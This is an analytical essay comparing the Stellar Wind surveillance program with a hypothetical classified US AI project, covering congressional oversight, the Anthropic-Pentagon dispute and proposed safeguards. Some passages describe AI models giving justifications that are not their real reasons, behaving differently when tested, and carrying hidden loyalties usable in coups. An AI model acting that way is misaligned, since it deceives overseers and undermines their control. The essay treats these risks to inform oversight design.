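Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, argued that government lawyers will struggle to trace a system's training data, especially if a contractor trained the system. Members of Congress may not know whether AI helped to write an intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also saw a problem with Deeks's preferred remedy, a law modeled on the reporting rules for covert action. Those rules were designed for separate events that officials can report one at a time, but an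 AI system may run continuously.

Suppose a secret model chooses phone numbers for surveillance, and an inspector general has to certify that it follows the rules. The NSA's inspector general did the same for human analysts, who had to justify each American target in writing. A model can also write a justification, but this may not be the real reason for its choice.

The inspector could ignore the reasons and check only the results. If he examines 59 randomly chosen targets and finds no mistakes, he can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of all the targets are correct. But if a mistake could kill someone, he might want the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake. The result applies only to cases like the ones he sampled. It may no longer hold once engineers retrain the model or analysts use it for something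 new, and it would be misleading from the start if the model behaved differently when tested.

A lawyer reviewing a secret AI project would have an even more basic problem, because a legal opinion can approve only the activity it describes. Patrick Philbin found the factual errors in John Yoo's opinions by learning from the NSA how the collection worked. An AI project's engineers might describe their model honestly to a lawyer in Philbin's position and still be wrong about what it would do.

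In some ways, though, a model is easier to inspect than a person. An inspector can give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the target's nationality, and see whether its answer changes, which nobody can do with an analyst. An inspector with enough time, skill and computing power can therefore partly work out how the model makes its decisions, provided that officials give him access to the project.

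Most of what went wrong with Stellar Wind required only the first black box, secrecy. An experienced lawyer could have spotted the gaps in Yoo's opinion just by reading it. The NSA's system for handling telephone records was a mild version of the second box, technical opacity, because no single person there fully understood it. But it was ordinary software, which engineers could at least examine line by line.

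### How the parts compare

Neither Deeks's essay nor Patel's review discusses Stellar Wind, so the pairings in this table are inferences. The last column shows which claims about AI have a published source.

| Stellar Wind | A secret AI project | Basis for the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Threat memoranda supported each renewal | Officials cite competition with China | Deeks, as reported by Patel |
| Yoo's legal opinion was closed to most lawyers | A secret opinion sets out how the government may use the model | Inference |
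| The White House controlled the access list | A few officials decide who may test the model or see the results | Inference from Deeks's account of classification |
| Telephone companies supplied the data | Private companies supply models, chips and staff | Deeks and Patel |
| Collection went beyond the president's orders | The model develops abilities that its written approval did not anticipate | Inference |

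Competition with China might be an even more durable justification than terrorism. Jack Goldsmith acknowledged in his 2004 opinion that the case for warrantless surveillance could weaken if the threat receded. A race has no similar stopping point, because a country always has to either catch up or protect its lead. The White House already says on its website that America is in a race and intends to win it. Patel reports that Deeks worries Congress has little interest in oversight because both parties agree on this point.

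The comparison is weakest on the legal opinion. Philbin and Goldsmith could object to Stellar Wind because FISA restricted surveillance and made violations a crime. Congress has passed no comparable law on building advanced AI, and according to Deeks, only the executive branch has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. A secret project to train a model might therefore be legal, leaving a conscientious lawyer little to object to. The conflict would more likely come later, if the government used the model for something the law restricts, such as reading Americans' messages.

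A recent Pentagon project, though not an AI one, reportedly had a short access list in Congress. According to a Politico story summarized in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April*, the Pentagon created a classified office in April 2026 to sabotage foreign weapons technology, and only a limited number of congressional staff appear to have been briefed. A Pentagon spokesman called the account "simply not true" and said the department would give the committees the information they needed.

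Because advanced AI is general-purpose, its uses are especially likely to go beyond what a written approval covers. An order that lets an agency use a model to translate intercepted messages may not mention using it to summarize them. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of everything a target in Pakistan has discussed, and the model gathers all the messages from one American correspondent in Ohio. The analyst never typed the American's name, so the system might not log a search for it. The search filters that the FISA Court reportedly objected to in March 2026 raised a much simpler version of this problem.

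### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Deeks lists technology companies among the outsiders who might restrain a secret program. Patel doubted that they would, because the companies were eager for national security work and often warned against regulation. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this in 2026.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Emails disclosed in court show that the dispute was over these limits, not access to the models (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*).

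On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon formally labeled the company a supply chain risk, a term it normally reserves for businesses tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations violated the First Amendment. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

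The Pentagon has reasons for its position beyond wanting to be obeyed. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that many of its suppliers make weapons, so an AI tool they are barred from using for weapons development puts the supply chain at risk. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. It is also reasonable to ask why a company's unelected executives should decide which lawful actions the military may take.

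But in a secret program, the meaning of "all lawful purposes" depends on who interprets the law. The NSA could tell the telephone companies that the attorney general had approved Stellar Wind. A company whose contract covered all lawful purposes would have had no contractual ground to refuse. An exception for the mass surveillance of Americans would have given the company a ground to refuse, at least for the bulk telephone records.

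Such an exception also has to be enforceable. The telephone companies knew what data they were handing over, even if they did not know what the NSA did with it. An AI company whose model runs on the government's classified network may know less, because it may not see the questions officials ask.

The military still had AI after Anthropic's refusal. Eight other companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified systems, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic also kept some government business, and expanded a deal with civilian agencies on October 27 (Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). But other companies will have noticed that exclusion from military work has, according to Anthropic, cost it billions of dollars.

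This looks a lot like 2001, when three willing companies gave the NSA most of the access it wanted and other companies' refusals made little difference. The main improvement is that the argument over Claude took place in public and in court, whereas a company that refused to join Stellar Wind could not explain why to its customers or to Congress.

### When a project needs fewer people

The most important difference may be how many people a secret project needs. The March 2004 revolt worked because Bush wanted the attorney general's signature and the FBI's cooperation, and feared losing the officials who could provide them. The leaks also came from people doing necessary jobs, such as Thomas Tamm at the Justice Department, Mark Klein at AT&T and Edward Snowden at the NSA.

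*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. People who tried to seize power in the past needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. AI systems that did the same work would make those soldiers and officials unnecessary. The paper emphasizes the risks from systems loyal to an individual leader, loyalties that developers hide in a system during training, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models. A compartment could easily create such exclusive access.

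Another 2025 paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, covers internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own organization before or instead of releasing it. A developer could use its best models to speed up its own research, and outsiders would see neither the models nor the gains. The paper warns that a small group could build up great power this way without anyone noticing. It is mainly about companies, but a classified project would be even harder for outsiders to observe.

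The more people know about an abuse, the more likely it is that someone will expose or stop it. Suppose each person who knows has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. With 3,033 people, the number cleared for Stellar Wind, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them acts. With 300 people the chance is 26 percent, and with 30 it is 3 percent.

The real odds would not follow this formula, because people influence one another and some are much better placed to act than others. The people on the access list are also the wrong group to count, since Tamm and Klein were never on it. They noticed the program because it affected their ordinary work. Automating that work could remove more potential witnesses than shortening the list would.

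Replacing human staff with AI would remove less protection than the theory suggests, because human staff were a weak check on Stellar Wind. Thousands of people knew about the program, and nearly all of them went along with it, often because lawyers had told them it was legal.

The officials who mattered most in 2004 were also hard to replace for reasons mostly unrelated to the work they produced. An AI system could have drafted Goldsmith's 108-page opinion, but it could not have threatened to resign, and its certification would not have reassured the telephone companies as the attorney general's did. FISA requires the personal approval of certain officials, so AI could not replace them in that role unless Congress amended the law. The greater risk is that AI replaces the people below them, who find problems and bring them to officials with the power to object.

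AI systems could also take over some of the refusing from staff, since developers already train them to turn down certain requests. The developer and its customers decide how often they refuse. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request has an innocent explanation, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal team. But a model trained to refuse as rarely as possible would be a poor substitute for staff who might have objected.

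The argument about fewer people also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's proposed terms would have kept a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a lethal strike (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026)). That person's practical ability to refuse would depend on how much time and information the system allowed.

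### What would be harder to hide

Stellar Wind was cheap, and the NSA ran it from existing offices and phone company buildings. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centers with their own power supplies, which show up in satellite images and local planning records. It also costs far more, so more members of Congress would probably have to approve the funding, even if its purpose were left out of the budget.

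However, people can see a building without knowing what happens inside it, as with the AT&T building in San Francisco that contained Room 641A. The government could also rent space in a commercial data center or adapt a model that a company had already trained. Adapting a model would take much less computing power than training one from scratch.

Commercial competition helps outsiders too. As long as several companies sell advanced models, independent researchers can study them and reasonably guess what a secret model can do. Deeks adds that public opinion about commercial AI can affect which tools companies develop, and therefore which ones the government can choose. Rival companies would probably notice if a government project started hiring their best researchers or buying up their chips. A centralized project that absorbed the leading companies would eliminate most of these advantages.

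The people building AI are also unusually outspoken. In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of this, writing that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model for six weeks (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article).

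On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI also called for limits on AI development. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, described Anthropic's plan as an attempt to write rules that only large companies could afford to follow. This argument was public, so the White House could not have treated it as a leak.

Much of this openness would disappear inside a classified project. An engineer who can now complain to a reporter about an unsafe model could be prosecuted for doing so once cleared into the project. Stellar Wind's history suggests that some people would speak anyway, but in that case it took more than four years, and several of those who spoke lost their careers.

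### The security case for tight compartments

A government building advanced AI would have a stronger reason for secrecy than the White House had in 2001. When *The New York Times* exposed Stellar Wind, terrorists learned something about how the NSA worked, but they did not gain the ability to tap American cables. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets most of its capability without paying for the years of research behind it. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards.

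The podcast host Rob Wiblin thought it "entirely possible" that China was already stealing weights from American companies (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Any serious project would have to plan for that risk, and the obvious precaution is to limit the number of people and computers with access to the weights. A foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or hack anyone who has access.

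An overseer rarely needs a copy of the model's weights. An inspector could test the model on the project's own secure computers. A lawyer needs an accurate description of what the model does and how officials use it, and a member of Congress needs to know the test results and the legal theory. Sharing this information would carry some risk, because a rival could learn from the test results what is possible, but the rival would not get the model. With Stellar Wind, the White House restricted access to the legal opinion more tightly than knowledge of the surveillance.

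The hardest case would be a capability that is valuable only while it stays secret. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency group to review it. If a classified NSA project had found a practical version, the agency would have had to choose between warning everyone who relied on the encryption and using the attack to read foreign messages. It would have had a real security argument for telling almost nobody, and only the people on the access list could have questioned that argument.

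## Safeguards for a secret AI project, tested against this case

Congress has closed some of the gaps that let Stellar Wind escape review, but it wrote the new rules for spying and secret weapons, not AI. How well they would work on a secret AI project depends on which agency ran it and whether the president could remove its overseers.

### Written notice and the legal basis

In 2010 Congress tightened the rules for telling its members about covert action. The president must now report each approval in writing, according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. If he tells only the Gang of Eight, he must give them written reasons and give the other members of the intelligence committees a general description. After 180 days he must either let all the members see the approval or submit new reasons for withholding it. He must also record which members he told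 and when.

These rules would have missed Stellar Wind, because covert action still excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence.

The 2010 change that does apply to collection lets either intelligence committee ask for a program's legal basis. Had it existed in 2003, Senator Rockefeller could have used it, but it might not have got him John Yoo's opinion. According to Lawfare's *Key Points in the FY2010 Intelligence Authorization Act*, the Obama administration took the change to require only an explanation of the legal basis, which could take any form and leave out privileged information. Robert Chesney, the law professor who wrote the article, concluded that the committees could not use the change to demand a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel.

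Even a one-page explanation would have given a committee lawyer something to compare with FISA, though it would not have exposed Yoo's factual mistakes.

A committee also has to know that a program exists before it can ask about it. A project that only trains an AI model may not count as an intelligence activity, in which case the committees could not use this rule until an agency started using the model to spy.

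Two older parts of the covert action law would be worth copying for AI. Under that law, the president cannot approve something that has already happened, which would have ruled out Bush's claim in March 2004 that his earlier orders had always covered the disputed collection. The president must also notify Congress of significant changes. For an AI project, Congress could define significant changes to include a dangerous new ability found in testing, or a use the original approval did not mention.

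### Special access programs and the stealth bomber

Congress has more experience with secret technology than with secret surveillance. Special access programs are Pentagon projects with tighter access rules than Top Secret, and their reporting rules grew out of a dispute over the B-2 stealth bomber. Collier (2026) recounts this history in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*.

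From 1977 the Pentagon kept its research on stealth aircraft, which radar could barely detect, exceptionally secret, and only eight members of Congress knew about it. But the B-2 bomber was too expensive to hide from the people paying for it. Senator John Glenn warned the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that concealing the cost was eroding support in Congress. In 1986 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked Weinberger for basic figures, and he released some of them.

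In December 1987 Congress required annual reports on the Pentagon's special access programs, and in 1990 it added a rule that the defense committees must get 30 days' notice before any such program starts. Congress was able to follow the cost of the B-2, a secret weapon, without exposing how it worked. Many of the bomber's innovations are still classified.

The 30-day rule was in force in 2001, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Yet the NSA began collecting before anyone had briefed Congress. The White House evidently did not treat Stellar Wind as a special access program. In 2022 Congress passed two more laws that make this kind of omission harder, so the rules now depend on who runs the program:

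| Who runs the program | Who must be told | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | The armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days' notice |
| An intelligence agency | The intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders | Notice, without which the agency may not spend money on it |
| Another department with special access programs | Congressional leaders and the committees responsible for it | 30 days' notice |
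| Anyone else, such as the White House | The four party leaders only | 30 days' notice, and a briefing before any spending |

The last row comes from the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which expressly includes programs set up "at the direction of the President". It leaves out the intelligence agencies because they have their own law, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, which covers only programs created or managed under a particular intelligence directive. A president who set up a program inside the NSA by his own order, as Bush did with Stellar Wind, could argue that neither law applied. He would still have the general duty to inform the intelligence committees, which Bush also had.

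A White House AI project would clearly fall under the catch-all law, but only four members of Congress would have to know about it. That law doesn't give them the right to bring a lawyer or an engineer.

The reports also give Congress only a brief description of each program, its cost and, in many cases, its main milestones. A report on an AI project could therefore show that engineers had finished training a model on time and within budget, but omit what the model could do and which laws might restrict its use. Collier writes that the requirements are still in force, but a note in the U.S. Code lists the Pentagon's annual reports as ending on December 31, 2021. The note does not affect the 30-day rule.

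### Staff, inspectors and a second legal opinion

The easiest improvement would be to let the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee choose a lawyer and an engineer apiece to help them, who would automatically get access to any program the member learned about. That would give eight more people access, less than 2 percent of the number who had access to Stellar Wind by June 2002.

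The arrangement would fail if the executive branch could refuse or delay the clearances. Congress has had this problem getting access for its own auditors at the GAO. The 2010 law required the director of national intelligence to write rules for the GAO's access to intelligence agencies, but his general counsel said the law gave him "wide latitude" in doing so, according to Lawfare. A staff member's access would be reliable only if the law itself granted it.

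An inspector general with access from the first day would have fixed a more specific failure. The NSA's inspector general had to wait ten months, during which analysts broke rules they had never seen in writing. An inspector general for an AI project would also need staff who could test the model themselves. But inspectors general mostly check whether people follow their instructions. The NSA's inspector general never saw Yoo's full opinion while Stellar Wind was running, so he was poorly placed to judge whether the instructions rested on sound legal reasoning.

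A rule requiring a second legal opinion could give lawyers who had not written the first one 60 days to review it. They would need to talk to the engineers as well as read the opinion, since Patrick Philbin found Yoo's factual mistakes by visiting the NSA. They would also have to report any disagreement to someone who could act on it. James Baker doubted Yoo's opinion in early 2002 but had no means of challenging it.

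The White House could still choose a reviewer who was likely to agree, but this is less of a danger than it sounds, because it chose Philbin too. The bigger problem for an AI project is that a second lawyer would have as little law to apply as the first.

### Court advisers and expiry dates

When Judge Kollar-Kotelly ruled in 2004 that bulk internet records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, she heard only the government's side. Since 2015 the FISA Court has had to keep a list of at least five outside experts and appoint one as an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. An adviser could have argued against the government's broad reading of "relevant", though advisers cannot appeal if they lose.

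But an adviser can help only after the government brings a case, and it brought none during Stellar Wind's first 33 months. No court has a comparable role in approving AI projects. Before advisers could make much difference, Congress would have to require court approval for some uses of AI, such as searching Americans' messages with a model.

Expiry dates need someone independent, though not necessarily a court, to decide on renewal. Bush himself decided whether to renew his orders. The 180-day rule for covert action has the same flaw, because the president can keep submitting new reasons for secrecy. By contrast, Congress has to renew Section 702 of FISA, which in 2026 gave the law's critics bargaining power that Rockefeller never had.

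An AI project would also need a rule about what happens after the expiry date. The NSA can stop collecting when a surveillance order expires, but a trained model would still exist, and officials could go on using it unless the law made them shut it down.

### Routes for whistleblowers

Since 1996, the U.S. Code has required the secrecy agreements that intelligence contractors sign to make clear that they may still disclose information to Congress or report lawbreaking to an authorized official. So contractors already had a right to tell Congress in 2001, but it was hard to find a member who was free to act on the information.

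One solution would be a lawyer in Congress who has access to every compartment and can take complaints from anyone. Thomas Tamm and Mark Klein were never on Stellar Wind's access list, so a complaint channel open only to project staff would not have helped them.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a way for employees to raise disagreements about safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The paper's model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee who disagrees about a safety matter can take it to a three-person panel, preferably of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In an AI project, the employee could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and could appeal the result.

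The panel is more useful than a hotline because it has to reach a decision. If Baker could have taken his doubts about Yoo's opinion to such a panel, the Justice Department might have begun its review more than a year earlier.

According to Hastings-Woodhouse, nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers people who make such complaints through internal dissent channels. Contractors who warn about a danger to the public have to point to one that is "substantial and specific", which is hard when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. She suggests also protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Even a good law might not reassure people who remember what happened to Thomas Drake.

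### Proposals for a centralized AI project

The dissent channel is part of a larger plan. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for a project in which the US government took direct control of AGI development. She does not argue for or against such a project. The features deal with different problems, and only some of them resemble anything that went wrong with Stellar Wind:

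| Proposed feature | Main concern | Nearest problem in Stellar Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports and a dissent channel | Oversight and technical safety | Baker's objections to Yoo's opinion led nowhere |
| Rules for pausing | Technical safety | Collection continued during the March 2004 dispute |
| A board with binding authority | Technical safety | The president approved his own program |
| Internal audit and a risk monitoring team | Oversight | The NSA's inspector general was shut out for ten months |
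| A unit for intelligence and crisis planning | Foreign policy | Threat memoranda supported every renewal |
| Research on verifying treaties | Foreign policy | None |
| Limits on AI doing AI research | Technical safety | None |

The board is the most powerful of these. Congress would give it the legal authority to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Before each major step, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model was safe for a particular use. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

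Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that engineers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause, and a government that believed it was in a race would be tempted to lower the standard instead.

She also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. This would give a junior engineer far more power over the project than anyone below the president had over Stellar Wind. A saboteur could abuse that power, but only for a short time.

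The board's authority would be limited as far as possible to technical safety, leaving the strategic uses of AI to others. The paper also mostly sets aside the danger that a few people could use the project to gain too much power, though it recommends planning for an attempted coup from inside. Suppose the board approves a model that passes every safety test, and the president then orders staff to use it to read Americans' email. The board might have no say over that order. Most of the dispute over Stellar Wind was likewise about whether the president could legally order the surveillance, not whether the NSA's equipment was dangerous.

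Urgent warnings would have a similar limit. The paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, which in its first year cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The warnings would go to the president, the board and teams within the project, but the paper does not list Congress as a recipient. Reports of the NSA's violations of Bush's orders also went to the president, who had little reason to tell anyone else.

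Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the crisis planning unit, which would track foreign AI projects, from the people building AGI, so that the builders could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. This is sensible, but separation alone did not help with Stellar Wind. The program's threat memoranda came from outside the NSA and still did not cover whether it was reducing the threat. A report on China's progress would likewise need to cover whether the American project was making the country safer.

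The limits on automated research address a problem that the overseers of 2001 did not face. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI makes research 30 times faster, people may need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. A team of ten reviewers would have to grow to 300, or the project would have to slow down. She recommends a hard limit on the speed-up. A slower project would be easier to check, and it would also be easier to keep secret because far fewer reviewers would need access.

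### Overseers the president can remove

Most of these safeguards depend on officials, and a president can fire many of those officials. In January 2025, days after returning to power, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. One of them was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general.

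In 2014 Congress took the choice of the NSA's inspector general away from the agency's director and gave it to the president, with Senate confirmation. Storch was the first person to hold the post under the new rule. An inspector general no longer had to worry about being fired by the director he was investigating. But the president could fire him, so the reform would do less to protect an inspector general investigating a president's own program, as Stellar Wind was.

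Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back, partly because he could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again.

Trump also dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. That left one member on a five-seat board that needs three to take formal action. Two of the three sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's use of telephone records in 2009, ruled in their favor. An appeals court then put his decision on hold. By the autumn of 2025, trial judges had found both sets of dismissals unlawful, but none of the officials who sued had returned to work.

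A president can get much the same result by not appointing anyone. Congress made the privacy board an independent agency in 2007, but its first members did not take office until 2012. The board therefore had no members when Walton discovered how badly the NSA had been breaking its rules on telephone records.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the president nominate the members of her AI board and the Senate confirm them, as they do for the two nuclear safety bodies she uses as models. Trump dismissed a member of one of those bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, three months before she published her paper.

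But her proposal has an advantage over an inspector general. A program carries on with less scrutiny when its inspector general's post is empty, but the project has to stop if her board is empty, because nobody can approve the next training run. The ban on spending money on an intelligence compartment before notifying Congress works the same way. Under rules like these, a president who wants the project to continue needs overseers in place.

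A president could still fill the board with loyalists. The nuclear safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse prefers as a model limits each party to three of its five seats and requires members to be respected experts, which would make this harder. He could also ignore the board and claim that the Constitution allowed it, as Bush did with FISA. Then the safeguard would depend on officials refusing to go along, and on Congress or the public finding out.

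### What a longer access list costs

Everyone added to the list might leak, by accident or on purpose. The Manhattan Project was one of the most tightly guarded programs in American history, yet its security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of people passing on classified information, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

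Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and some of the cases were harmless. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, or roughly 87 for every leak investigation. This rate is only a rough guide, because people came and went, some of those who talked did not work for the project, and investigators must have missed some leaks. Suppose 25 more people had been told about Stellar Wind: the eight congressional staff described above, the other ten FISA Court judges, two reviewing lawyers, the NSA's inspector general and two assistants, and the two senior Justice Department officials who were left out. They would have added about 5 percent to the number who had access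 by June 2002 and, at the Manhattan Project's rate, led to about 0.3 leak investigations.

One serious leak can matter more than many careless remarks, so the average does not settle the question. The Manhattan Project's worst leaks came from scientists such as Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and passed its design to the Soviet Union. Telling Congress very little about the project did not stop him. Fuchs needed access to the design to do his job, but a lawyer checking whether a program is legal usually does not need that kind of technical detail.
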